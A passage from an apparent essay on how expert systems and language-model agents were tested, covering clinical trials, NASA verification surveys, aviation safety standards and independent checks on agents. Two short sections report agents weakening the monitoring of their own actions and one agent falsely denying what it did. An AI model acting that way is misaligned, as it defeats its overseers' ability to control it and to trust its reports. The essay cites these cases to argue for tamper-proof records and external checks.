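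Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, was much more critical of this whole line of research. He accepted that patients did better when hospitals introduced the system, but attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback. He thought future work should concentrate on those rather than on the computer. The program was also less accurate in three Scottish hospitals, where *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reported an accuracy of between 48 and 59 percent over 6,962 cases.

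Good results did not keep the abdominal pain program in use either. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. In the large trial, research assistants had entered the data for about 30 percent of the patients whose doctors were supposed to consult the computer, but an ordinary hospital had nobody to do this. The benefits of the first Leeds trial had also faded after it closed in 1972, perhaps because doctors needed the program, or perhaps because they needed the attention that came with it.

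### Language models in clinics

A more recent trial resembles de Dombal's in its setting but has a better comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others worked without it during the same period. Much like the experimental version of ONCOCIN, the tool read the patient's record as the clinician wrote it and raised an alert only when it found a likely mistake.

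Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly. OpenAI staff took part in the research. Penda also coached its clinicians to act on the alerts, so the result reflects both the tool and the coaching. It may not carry over to a clinic that only installs the software, just as the earlier results of de Dombal's program did not carry over to the seven English districts.

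Other studies show that people using a model can do much worse than the model alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the descriptions, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

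Physicians can lose some of a model's benefit too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers had carefully written the prompt for GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians had no training in using the model.

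Newer models have replaced all of these, and a better model may get the missing details by asking. But the two studies undermine the assumption behind the nine stages that developers can establish a system's competence before considering its users. A language model's answer depends on what the user types, so the same model may perform well with one group of people and badly with another. Testers have to measure the person and the model together, and compare the pair with each alone.

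### Agents at work

Some of the best field evidence about agents comes from software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group METR, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. They randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when the tools were allowed. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

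The study tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with today's tools. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers had probably become faster with AI, but it could not estimate the gain reliably because many did not want to do tasks without it. The gap the study found between what programmers believed and what it measured is the more lasting result. In de Dombal's trial, 94 percent of the doctors who answered a survey wanted the system to be more widely available. Such survey answers matter for stage 5, which tests whether people will use a system, but they cannot show whether it helps.

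A system's output can also pass tests without being ready to use. In another METR study from 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks. It passed the automated tests in about 38 percent of attempts, but reviewers found none of the work ready for the project to use. The work lacked documentation or tests of its own, or did not meet the project's standards. Similarly, when orders were incomplete, R1 produced correct configurations that the plant could not build from. Agents have improved greatly since that study, but a team that relies on automated tests still needs to check how much of the passing work people keep.

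Field use also reveals behaviour that nobody thought to test. In 2026, OpenAI published a series of accounts of its own agents misbehaving. In some, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own actions. Publishing such cases lets other developers turn them into tests.

To calculate a failure rate from the published incidents, a reader would also need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed. Digital could divide R1's problem reports by the number of orders, and somebody at the plant looked at each configuration, whereas nobody looks at every action of a busy agent. One of OpenAI's agents also falsely denied what it had done, which R1 could not do, so developers need records that the agent cannot alter.

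### When the supplier replaces the model

Staged release suits agents well. A company can first run a new model on copies of real tasks without letting it act, and have people examine the cases where it differs from the old one. The company can then give it a small share of the live work. The difficulty is the time this takes. Suppose a serious failure occurs once in 1,000 tasks. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs n tasks, where

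0.999^n = 0.05

which gives n of about 3,000. If the business handles 10,000 tasks a day and gives 1 percent of them to the new model, that takes 30 days. A supplier that replaces its model every four months leaves time for this, but not for much more.

A trial on the scale of de Dombal's doesn't fit this release schedule. Some of its hospitals had a one-year baseline and a two-year test period, and a supplier would have gone through nine models in that time. A company can sometimes keep an old version available until a trial ends, but then the result applies to a system it is about to stop using.

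XCON also changed constantly, but Digital kept up. Its maintainers chose each change, knew which rules they had edited and could concentrate their tests there. When a supplier replaces a language model, the company using it doesn't know where to concentrate its tests, so it must rerun its whole library of old cases before using the new model for any live work.

Digital's reporting system is the part of its approach that transfers best. Staff filed a form when a configuration looked wrong, one engineer found the cause, and a named group fixed it. A company can keep such a system running however often the model changes. It can also run an ongoing trial as part of its daily work by randomly assigning some tasks to the old model, or to people working without a model, for as long as that is safe. Comparing groups over the same period avoids the main weakness of de Dombal's trial, and the comparison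 can continue when the model changes.

Users need retesting as well when the supplier replaces an agent's model. People who work with an agent for months learn which of its answers to check. After the replacement, they may keep checking for the old mistakes and miss the new ones, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. A test of the model alone would show the improvement but not the mistakes that users miss.

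## Surveys of how developers tested their systems

Published trials cover only a few well-known systems, so researchers had to ask other developers how they tested theirs. NASA wanted to know because it expected to use expert systems heavily in Space Station Freedom, which it was then planning. Hardly anyone had collected evidence on the common claim that developers tested such programs less thoroughly than conventional software.

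### The NASA and IBM survey

*Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, by Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, describes a survey that NASA ran with IBM. According to the project's own report, *Expert system verification and validation survey, delivery 4* (1990), the aim was to learn how well developers were dealing with each known difficulty of verification and validation (V&V). Seventy people answered, about 65 of them developers and about five users. Nearly three-quarters of the systems were in aerospace, and most diagnosed faults. Seventy percent were in operation and the rest were prototypes. The systems took an average of 23 person-months to build, and the largest took 200.

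Fifty-two percent of the systems had no documented requirements, so there was nothing to verify them against. Developers mostly decided what the program should do by consulting the expert (75 percent) or by building a prototype and looking at it (43 percent).

Part of the reason was that requirements for these tasks are hard to write, though only 35 percent of respondents called them hard to develop and 25 percent called them easy. The follow-up interviews suggest another reason. Several developers associated written requirements with the waterfall model, in which a team finishes and approves each stage of a project before starting the next. Some thought such a formal process would be disastrous for an expert system. Others built a prototype first, wrote the requirements afterwards and tested the prototype against them. This gives later maintainers something to test against, but it is a poor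 way to discover that the prototype does the wrong job.

On average, developers spent 24 percent of their effort on verification and validation. Sixty-six percent used functional testing, 59 percent had the expert check the rules, and 44 percent used structural testing. Each technique in the survey was used alone on at least one project. This is worrying because, in the planted-fault experiments, each method missed faults that others caught.

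SAIC reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from telephone interviews and site visits. Developers of expert systems who did any verification or validation almost always left it until the whole system was finished, and then usually ran test cases without a systematic plan.

### Less accurate than expected, but reliable

The NASA survey also asked people to judge their own systems, and the answers seem to contradict each other.

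| Judgement | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Expected the system to be at least as accurate as the expert | 79% |
| Thought it less accurate than expected | 75% |
| Thought it less accurate than the expert | 62% |
| Thought it at least as reliable as typical conventional software | 96% of those with an opinion |
| Thought it more reliable than conventional software | 51% of those with an opinion |

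If the same people answered both questions, at least 58 percent of them (62 + 96 − 100) thought their system was both less accurate than the expert and at least as reliable as ordinary software.

Both can be true because the first question compares the program with a skilled person, and the second compares it with other programs, which also have flaws. "Reliable" can also mean that a program runs without crashing and gives the same answer every time, so an expert system that repeats the same wrong diagnosis can be reliable in that sense.

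The answers could also be wrong, because nearly all of them came from people rating their own work. The few users who responded were more critical of accuracy than the developers were. All of them rated verification and validation as hard, whereas a third of the developers called it easy. Five users are too few to show how users in general felt, but the difference is in the direction one would expect. Developers also had no agreed way to decide what counted as a failure when nobody had written down what the system should do.

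The estimates of accuracy have a similar weakness. Thirty-nine percent of respondents estimated that their system was less than 90 percent accurate, but such an estimate depends on which cases the system has handled. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a program that predicts which companies will go bankrupt. In any year, 95 to 98 percent of American companies do not go bankrupt, so a program that always predicted survival would be useless even though it was at least 95 percent accurate.

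In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, a later account of the same project, French, Culbert and Hamilton say they could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations had been too high. The survey is therefore better evidence about what developers did than about how good their systems were. Its figures on what developers did are also uncertain, since a sample of 70 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points and the respondents were not chosen at random.

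### What the interviews added

The 44 percent figure for structural testing had surprised Kelley and colleagues, because researchers thought the method difficult to apply to rules. The interviews showed that many of the developers who reported it had only written test cases meant to exercise all the rules, or at least the important ones, without measuring which rules had fired. Some thought that anything more formal would take too much effort. In the questionnaire, 63 percent had named test coverage as a problem. French and colleagues add that many interviewees did not know about existing techniques for measuring it.

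Developers also generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others, and nobody appeared to have tested how rules interacted. *Tool Support for Finding and Preventing Faults in Rule Bases* (Zacharias, 2008) describes a later project, Project Halo, in which six senior science students wrote rules from textbooks so that a program could answer exam questions. One chemistry student wrote 175 rules that worked well separately but interfered with one another in ways she could not diagnose, and she ended up switching them all off. The project's evaluation found it important to rerun every test after only a few changes, because the changes broke the rule base in unexpected places.

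The students resembled many of the people in the NASA survey, who were experts in their subject with little experience of programming. Some developers thought it best for the expert to build the whole system. Kelley and colleagues disagreed, partly because experts often do not solve problems the way they think they do. Having the expert build the system also weakens the check that 59 percent of respondents relied on. An expert who reviews rules based on his own knowledge is likely to repeat his own mistakes, and if he wrote the rules too, nobody else has looked at them. O'Keefe and O'Leary dismissed this kind of approval as a way to validate a system, though they saw why it might appeal to anyone worried about legal liability.

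The line between prototypes and operational systems was also unclear. One respondent called a system "an operational prototype", and another described one as just a prototype but with many users. This is risky because a developer can reasonably skip requirements and thorough tests for a demonstration, and may never return to them if people start using it. Some teams planned to use their prototype as an operational system and certified it before relying on it. Others recognised the danger and took steps to prevent people from using a prototype by accident.

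Kelley and colleagues asked about "real-time performance analysis", by which they meant predicting how long a system would take to respond. The question failed because many respondents thought it meant making the system run fast enough. A third of all respondents named it as a problem, but nobody can tell how many of them meant predicting response times.

### Other surveys of rule-based systems

In a postal survey published in 1991, Daniel O'Leary asked 34 developers of expert systems how they divided their validation effort. In 2008 Zacharias, who summarises that survey, asked developers of rule-based systems only which methods they used. The two columns below therefore measure different things, though the methods match closely.

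| Method | Share of validation effort (O'Leary, 1991) | Share of developers using it (Zacharias, 2008) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests with real data | 31% | 74% |
| Tests with invented data | 18% | 50% |
| Expert reviews the rules | 18% | 53% |
| Developer reviews the rules | 13% | 57% |
| Expert uses the system during development | 12% | 14% |

Of these five methods, testing with real data came first in both surveys and use by the expert during development came last. Early use is one of the few ways to find out that a system gives correct answers nobody can use, as Digital discovered when R1 configured incomplete orders. O'Leary's respondents saw determining whether the knowledge was complete and ensuring that it was correct as the greatest potential problems. In 2008, determining completeness still ranked second among the difficulties, after debugging.

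Ninety percent of the developers in 2008 tested their systems in some way, but only 31 percent did regression testing and 19 percent measured how much of the rule base their tests covered. Zacharias asked about structural testing with coverage measurements, whereas many of the 44 percent in the NASA survey had measured nothing, so the drop from 44 to 19 percent does not show that practice had got worse.

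In the NASA survey, 77 percent of respondents said that changes to their system only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour. The low figure for regression testing also casts doubt on this encouraging result, because developers who do not rerun old cases would miss much of such behaviour.

Zacharias had 63 usable responses, mostly from people he reached through mailing lists and blogs about rule-based systems. They probably liked the technology, and they rated rule bases as more reliable than conventional programs, much as NASA's respondents had. Some also seem to have misunderstood questions. Five said they used algorithmic debugging, in which a program locates a fault by asking the user whether intermediate results are correct. For three of the five, Zacharias found no sign that such a debugger existed for the software they used. He concluded that his short explanation had probably not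 made the term clear.

These findings do not show that developers of expert systems were unusually careless. Zacharias cites a survey of open-source software by Zhao and Elbaum, in which over half of the projects spent more than 20 percent of their development time on testing but only 5 percent calculated any measure of coverage. Kelley and colleagues also suspected that some of their findings had little to do with expert systems. Most of the systems were small, separate from any larger program and free of the controls that NASA imposed on its major software. Neither survey compared expert systems with other small programs written by non-programmers, which would have been a fair comparison.

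### NASA's attempt to improve practice

Many developers did not know the existing testing techniques, so NASA and IBM designed a four-day workshop to teach them. It explained why testing mattered and summarised more than 50 methods, with worksheets for the most useful. *Expert system verification and validation study* records five workshops in one period of the contract. Participants liked the workshops, but when the organisers contacted a few of them several weeks later, the most common answer was that they had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned.

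The organisers then worked directly with two projects. One was the Bus Loss Smart System, which helped flight controllers notice and analyse electrical faults on the Space Shuttle. In this part of NASA, the expert, the developer and the user were usually the same flight controller. The controllers rarely wrote down requirements and thought formal inspections cost too much. They tested the system with simulations based on telemetry and with about ten special cases, and stopped testing when it passed.

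French and colleagues proposed a fuller set of requirements and a statistical test. The simulations would include at least one failure of every electrical bus (a line that distributes power) that the system monitored. Testers would record each error, how serious it was and how long the system had been running, and use these to estimate reliability instead of relying on a developer's opinion. But when the consultants left, the project had only draft requirements and a draft design, formal testing had not begun, and the team did not seem to be following the new approach as well as the consultants had hoped.

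The second project was to decide which prototypes built for the space station could go into its control centre. The consultants planned to check first whether each prototype was useful, and then whether it was correct, including whether it met a minimum competency. No prototype reached the second stage, mainly because so much of the station's design had changed by the time the prototypes were ready.

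French and colleagues called the results "moderately successful at best". They blamed the short engagement of six to eight months and the lack of any process to enforce the new methods after they left. Two projects are too few to show which of these mattered more. The developers had been taught the methods, had expressed interest in them and had experts on hand to help, so lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle.

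### What agent developers report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, is a comparable survey for language model agents. It drew on answers from 306 practitioners and detailed interviews about 20 agents in 26 fields. Seventy-four percent relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and 68 percent had agents that took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Seventy percent prompted ready-made models without training them further. The practitioners named reliability as their greatest difficulty.

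NASA's survey also found that developers relied on human judgement, but NASA's experts could read the rules and object to one before it caused a mistake. Somebody evaluating an agent mostly has to judge what it has already done. This is manageable when the agent stops after ten steps, but much harder on longer tasks, which agents have increasingly taken on since the survey.

Surveys depend on what developers choose to report. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, instead recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public or confirmed by email. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 highly autonomous agents. Results for the underlying model cannot replace such evaluations,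 because the tools and permissions in the scaffold determine how much harm a mistake can do.

An index of this kind tends to understate testing, whereas developers answering a survey may overstate it, as NASA's respondents did with structural testing. A company may run careful tests and publish nothing, so the 25 agents without published results are not necessarily untested. However, a customer deciding whether to trust one of them would find it hard to tell whether it had been tested.

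Public disclosure is still better than it was in the 1990s. NASA's survey reported only totals, so readers could not look up a particular system. The index names each agent, so customers can compare suppliers and other researchers can check the entries. An earlier edition found external safety evaluations for fewer than 10 percent of its 67 agents. The later edition found some information about outside testing for 7 of its 30. It covered fewer and more prominent products, so the rise may reflect the choice of agents more than a change in developers' behavior.

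## Why expert systems fell short of safety-critical standards

Nobody appears to have counted the expert systems that assessors examined and rejected under safety-critical standards, the rules for systems whose failure could kill or injure people. Without such a count, the common claim that most expert systems failed these standards lacks support. In 1988, Rushby could find no systematic failure data for any AI software. He also quotes Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle in which nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody had done it because nobody required it.

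### Rejected, never assessed or kept advisory

Most expert systems probably stayed out of safety-critical work because nobody submitted them for assessment. About half of the systems in NASA's survey had no written requirements for an assessor to check them against. Documented rejections are hard to find. NASA's backpack program had errors that would surely have made it fail a flight review, but it was a demonstration, and nobody had proposed to fly it.

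Other systems worked near dangerous equipment but only gave advice. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) cites a study that identified 287 expert systems for the electric power industry, 145 of them in the United States. Of the typical American examples it describes, one planned the refuelling of a test reactor in under 30 seconds, a job that had taken days or weeks. Another, at the Savannah River reactors, diagnosed faults from the pattern of 235 alarms and displayed the procedure for correcting them. All the examples were advisory, and only one, which presented emergency operating procedures, dealt with safety-related systems.

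According to Uhrig, American utilities seemed reluctant to let expert systems interact with safety equipment while problems such as validation remained unsolved. This is evidence that the utilities were cautious, but it does not show that the systems failed. The evidence is also limited to his examples, because he does not report how many of the 287 systems anyone had assessed for safety.

At least one rule-based program entered safety-critical service. In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA, a railway interlocking, which controls points and signals so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) explains that the company met strict safety requirements by using two channels of different design. A conventional program worked out the commands, and a rule-based program checked that they were safe. A prototype of the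 checker had between 100 and 200 rules. According to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002), Alcatel delivered an ELEKTRA system with 188 points to a marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest electronic interlocking operating in Austria.

The railway relied on both of ELEKTRA's channels together, so ELEKTRA does not show that a rule-based program could meet such requirements alone. The task also suited rules unusually well, because signalling engineers had long since written down which combinations of points and signals are unsafe.

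Looking only for expert systems that passed a safety assessment would also miss some successes. Rushby notes that a rule-based prototype sometimes clarified a problem so well that the team could build the final system as conventional software. Such a team would have had the best chance of passing, but its product would no longer have counted as an expert system.

### What the standards required

Safety standards differed between industries but had much in common. Developers had to write down what the system must do and trace each requirement to the part of the program that met it and the tests that checked it. They had to show that the program behaved predictably, and they needed more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

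Aviation had some of the most detailed rules. DO-178B, a 1992 standard accepted by regulators, sorted aircraft software into five levels by the worst effect an error could have.

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives to meet | What the tests had to exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Every decision, both ways |
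| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No code coverage required |
| E | None | 0 | No code coverage required |

At the upper levels, developers also had to trace the code back to the requirements, so that reviewers could find code that served no stated purpose. This is awkward for an expert system because a rule that came from an interview with a specialist may have no corresponding requirement.

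*Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Duke, 1988) describes a simpler scheme that NASA's Dryden flight centre used for research aircraft. It had three levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have. If a failure could only waste resources or give inaccurate results, engineers could test the system in an ordinary simulation. If it could ruin the mission, they needed a real-time simulation with a pilot. If it could kill someone or destroy the aircraft, they generally needed a simulation that included the flight hardware, or a replica of the aircraft's systems. A team could leave a known problem unrepaired if it declared the problem an "accepted risk" and let independent reviewers judge it before the flight.

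IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, first appeared between 1998 and 2000. It has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. The entry concerns programs that use AI to respond to faults while the system is running, not expert systems in general. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to justify it to the assessor.

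The SAIC guidelines for the nuclear industry, published in 1995, were written with expert systems in mind. The amount of checking they required depended on the stage of development, the type of component, and a class based on the system's complexity and the integrity it needed. For each combination, one of 16 packages listed the methods to use, their order, the testers' required qualifications, and the criteria for accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system.

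The US Food and Drug Administration took a different approach to programs that advised doctors. Its draft policies from 1987 and 1989 largely exempted software from active regulation if a competent person would intervene before the output could affect a patient. The nuclear industry also relied on human control. *Expert systems and nuclear safety* advised testers to confirm that the person using an expert system stayed in charge.

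Having a person in charge of an expert system reduces the risk only if that person checks its advice. Rushby repeats the folklore that people either rely on a decision aid completely or ignore it. If they rely on it completely, the program is in effect autonomous, and the person just carries out its decisions. Rushby offers no data for this, but it is a good reason to test whether users catch a system's mistakes before treating human oversight as a safeguard.

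Many well-known expert systems also predate the standards that people now have in mind, so they could not have failed them. MYCIN's developers had stopped work on its infectious disease rules 14 years before DO-178B appeared, and the expert system boom was over by the time IEC 61508 was published. Earlier standards existed, including the first DO-178 in 1982 and several for military software.

### NASA's 50 requirements

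The best evidence on whether expert systems could have met safety-critical standards comes from NASA's plans for Space Station Freedom. Kelley and colleagues collected 93 technical requirements for verifying and validating the station's software and merged them into 50. They then judged whether developers could satisfy each for an expert system.

Twenty-seven requirements were so general, or applied at such an early stage, that they suited both kinds of software equally. Developers could meet another seven with existing methods. The remaining 16 were uniquely difficult or impossible for expert systems to meet.

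Four of the 16 assumed that a project would go through fixed stages. For example, the procedure for documenting and releasing changes would have been a heavy burden on a team that revised its rules constantly. Another five relied on detailed system requirements, which expert system projects rarely had. The other seven had separate causes:

| Requirement | Difficulty for an expert system |
| --- | --- |
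| Identify the program's modules | There was no clear way to divide rules into modules. |
| Show that the program is maintainable | Nobody knew what made a rule base maintainable. |
| Map requirements to code | Mapping them to individual rules was too difficult, and there were no modules to use instead. |
| Analyse performance | Response times were hard to predict. |
| Test the program's paths | Rules had no paths in the usual sense. |
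| Have independent people verify it | The work depended heavily on the expert who had supplied the knowledge. |
| Verify bought-in components | Expert system languages had no common standard. |

Of the 50 requirements, 34 (68 percent) caused no special difficulty. Failing one essential requirement can be enough for rejection, so this percentage does not measure how close an expert system would have been to approval. The numbers are also a small team's judgement about the practice of the time, not the results of an assessment.

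Nine of the 16 difficulties came from how people ran projects and wrote requirements, which they could have changed. Only the other seven, or 14 percent of the 50, came from the technology and the expertise it depended on. Kelley and colleagues therefore recommended adapting the existing standards instead of writing separate ones. They added that it was often unclear where an expert system ended and the conventional software around it began.

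SAIC reached a similar conclusion after assessing 153 conventional checking techniques against 52 types of defect. It found that the techniques worked well for every component of an expert system except the knowledge base, for which they needed to be extended.

### Why the evidence was hard to produce

The lack of a specification was probably the most serious obstacle, because it made the other evidence harder to interpret. Gilstrap's *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* reports that NASA's Goddard centre decided to make written requirements mandatory for its most critical expert systems, but only after prototypes had resolved the main uncertainties. Goddard issued guidelines instead of standards for testing, because it thought nobody yet had enough experience to set standards.

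Some expert systems did have a specification from the start. Procedure trackers, for example, guided nuclear plant staff through a written procedure. That procedure contained the knowledge and the rules, so testers could check the program against it.

Other teams could discover the requirements by experiment. Duke's group built a rule-based autopilot to hold an F-15 fighter at a chosen altitude. One of its ten rules moved the stick forward if the aircraft's upward acceleration exceeded a limit. The first version worked very well from some starting conditions and badly from many others. After several revisions, the group could state what the autopilot should achieve, such as staying within 50 feet of the chosen altitude and climbing or descending no faster than 100 feet per second. The group planned to qualify the autopilot as a system whose failure could ruin a mission, but it had not yet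 flown. Duke conceded that a conventional program could easily have done the same job. He chose a simple task so that the team could develop its testing methods before attempting harder tasks.

Hidden dependence on the order of the rules made behaviour hard to predict. Rushby and Crow tried to prove properties of the backpack program using a simplified mathematical description of its engine, CLIPS. They failed because the program relied on how CLIPS chose between rules that matched at the same time, which the description left out. Some engines also took shortcuts that could lead them to draw conclusions that did not follow. Rushby gives the example of Prolog, a logic programming language whose interpreters usually omitted a check to save time.

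A third problem was that expert systems could fail without warning when a case fell outside their knowledge. Such cases could be common, as in the test of INTERNIST-1, where 23 of the 42 cases involved a major diagnosis the system had no profile for. A human expert can often fall back on common sense and recognise that a case is unfamiliar. Rushby adds that people tolerate mistakes from human experts that they would not accept from a machine doing a serious job.

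This problem was worst where expert systems seemed most valuable. Uhrig hoped they could help reactor operators in extremely rare accidents that normal training didn't cover. But few specialists understood such accidents, and there were hardly any real cases to test a program on.

Finally, developers could not run enough tests. Duke's autopilot needed at least eight tests at each combination of altitude and speed. That covered only up-and-down movement, and the full autopilot would also control sideways movement and speed. If each needed eight tests and the team had to try every combination, the total would be

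8 × 8 × 8 = 512

for each combination of altitude and speed. With 20 such combinations, the team would need 10,240 simulations before it tried a single equipment failure. For a conventional autopilot, engineers could do most of this work with simple mathematical models and run the full simulation at only a few points. They had no such models for rules.

### How much testing would be enough

Testing alone can show that failures are uncommon, but not that they are extremely rare. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p for which

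(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure show that the rate is probably below 1 percent.

The expert system tests were far smaller than this. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the infection in all ten meningitis cases. Even if those cases had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with missing the infection in up to 26 percent of cases. The rules generated from a model of a satellite's electrical system diagnosed all 14 simulated failures, which is compatible with failing to diagnose up to 19 percent of failures.

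US guidance for airliners requires catastrophic failures to be so improbable that they are expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, engineers would need about

3 / 0.000000001 = 3 billion hours

without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies. If one failure occurred along the way, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total. The conditions would also have to match real use throughout, and any change to the program would weaken the evidence collected before it.

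Software engineers had models that seemed to offer a shortcut, by predicting how failures would become rarer as programmers repaired faults. Rushby explains one of the most widely recommended. In his example, a program fails ten times per hour of computing at first, and its rate after t hours of testing and repair is

10 × e^(−t/10)

After 10 hours, the predicted rate is 3.68 failures per hour. By the same formula, it falls to about one failure in a billion hours after only 230 hours. Nobody could observe such a low rate in 230 hours, so the prediction depends on the model's assumption that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. If the program had one more fault that caused a failure once in a million hours, the tests would almost certainly miss it, and the true rate would be a thousand times higher than predicted.

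Rushby considered it rash to assume that such models would work for AI software without failure data to check them. DO-178B did not accept them as evidence for conventional software either, and relied instead on evidence of how developers had specified, built and checked the program. This was reasonable, but it was particularly hard on developers of expert systems, who often had little of that evidence.

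### Guaranteeing a minimum

Rushby proposed that developers prove only that the system always met its minimum competency, the limit on how badly it may perform, instead of trying to prove that the whole system performed well. They could measure its usual performance separately by comparing it with that of experts. Everything that did not involve expertise, such as the input format and response time, would have an ordinary specification.

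The planner in his aircraft-loading example was AALPS, a program built at SRI International, where he worked. Simple arithmetic is enough to check whether a plan keeps the aircraft balanced as the crew moves vehicles to the door and drops them by parachute.

Suppose an aircraft weighs 40 tonnes without its cargo and balances 9 metres from the nose. With cargo, its centre of gravity must stay between 8.5 and 9.5 metres from the nose. The plan puts vehicles of 10, 8 and 6 tonnes at 4, 10 and 15 metres. At take-off, the centre of gravity is at

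(40 × 9 + 10 × 4 + 8 × 10 + 6 × 15) / 64 = 8.9 metres

which is within the limits. When the 6-tonne vehicle reaches the door, 20 metres from the nose, the centre moves to 9.4 metres, which is still safe. After the vehicle drops, it moves to

(40 × 9 + 10 × 4 + 8 × 10) / 58 = 8.3 metres

and the checking program rejects the plan. It does not need to know how AALPS chose the plan or what a better one would be. Engineers can examine a few lines of arithmetic far more thoroughly than a large rule base, so they can give a guarantee for the combined system that they could not give for AALPS.

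Gilstrap thought it unreasonable to require an expert system to pass every test, because human experts do not always succeed. Duke would accept answers that were not the best, but insisted that a critical system must never give an unacceptable one. Both positions are sensible and compatible if the developers have defined which answers are unacceptable.

The remedy has limits. An empty aircraft is balanced, so a program that loaded nothing would pass a balance check. A check can guarantee safety by blocking actions only if doing nothing is safe. An interlocking can usually hold trains at a signal, but a patient with meningitis may die without treatment. Some minimum requirements are also as hard to check as the original task. A simple program can stop MYCIN from prescribing a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, but to guarantee that MYCIN never missed a treatable infection, the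 checker would have to diagnose the patient.

The checker must also make different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 plans, and the checker misses one dangerous error in 10,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100 million. But if both take the vehicles' weights from the same faulty list, the checker may approve every dangerous plan that results. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

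### Independent checks on agents

Minimum competency transfers well to language model agents because it does not depend on how the system reaches its decisions. A company may not be able to specify what a good purchasing agent does, but it can forbid payments above $1,000 or to unapproved suppliers. A program between the agent and the bank can enforce both limits, whatever the model produces.

The check has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones, just as the balance check covers every stage of unloading. If the limit applies only to individual payments, an agent can spend $10,000 by making ten payments of $1,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total. It should run the check where the agent cannot change it, since some of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring of their own actions.

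Many harmful actions have no such simple test. A program can block an email to an outside address, but it cannot reliably detect a misleading one. Having a second language model check the email may be worthwhile, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee Rushby wanted, because the second model may share the first one's mistakes and be misled by the same text. Where no simple check exists, restricting what the agent can do is safer than relying on another model.

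Agents have one advantage over expert systems, which is that they can accumulate trials quickly. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day completes about 1.2 million in four months. If none of them leads to a serious failure, the rate is probably below

3 / 1,200,000 = 0.0000025

or 2.5 in a million tasks. That is much stronger evidence than any expert system developer had, but it assumes that somebody would have noticed every serious failure and that future tasks will resemble past ones. An attacker can deliberately look for the rare input that makes the agent fail, so the calculation says little about attacks. And when the supplier replaces the model, the company has to start counting again.

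### Cheaper proofs

Rushby recommended considering formal verification for the most critical requirements. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. It took so much work that, for a long time, only a few projects used it. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Such proofs now take much less work from specialists, because language models can write many of them. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

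For agents, proof is most useful for showing that the checks around the model work. For example, a developer could prove that no sequence of requests makes the payment program exceed its limits. The proof would hold even if the model behaved badly or an attacker controlled it, provided the model could reach the bank only through the payment program.

A proof covers only the stated property. A proof that a program cannot crash does not show that it computes the right answer, and a proof about the payment program cannot show that $1,000 was a sensible limit. A person still has to read the stated property and decide whether it captures what the company wants to prevent. This is now likely to be the harder part of the work, as it was for expert systems.

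Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will behave safely in general. The main obstacle is that "behaves safely" is not a precise specification, which is the same problem Gilstrap described.

### Standards and safety cases for learned systems

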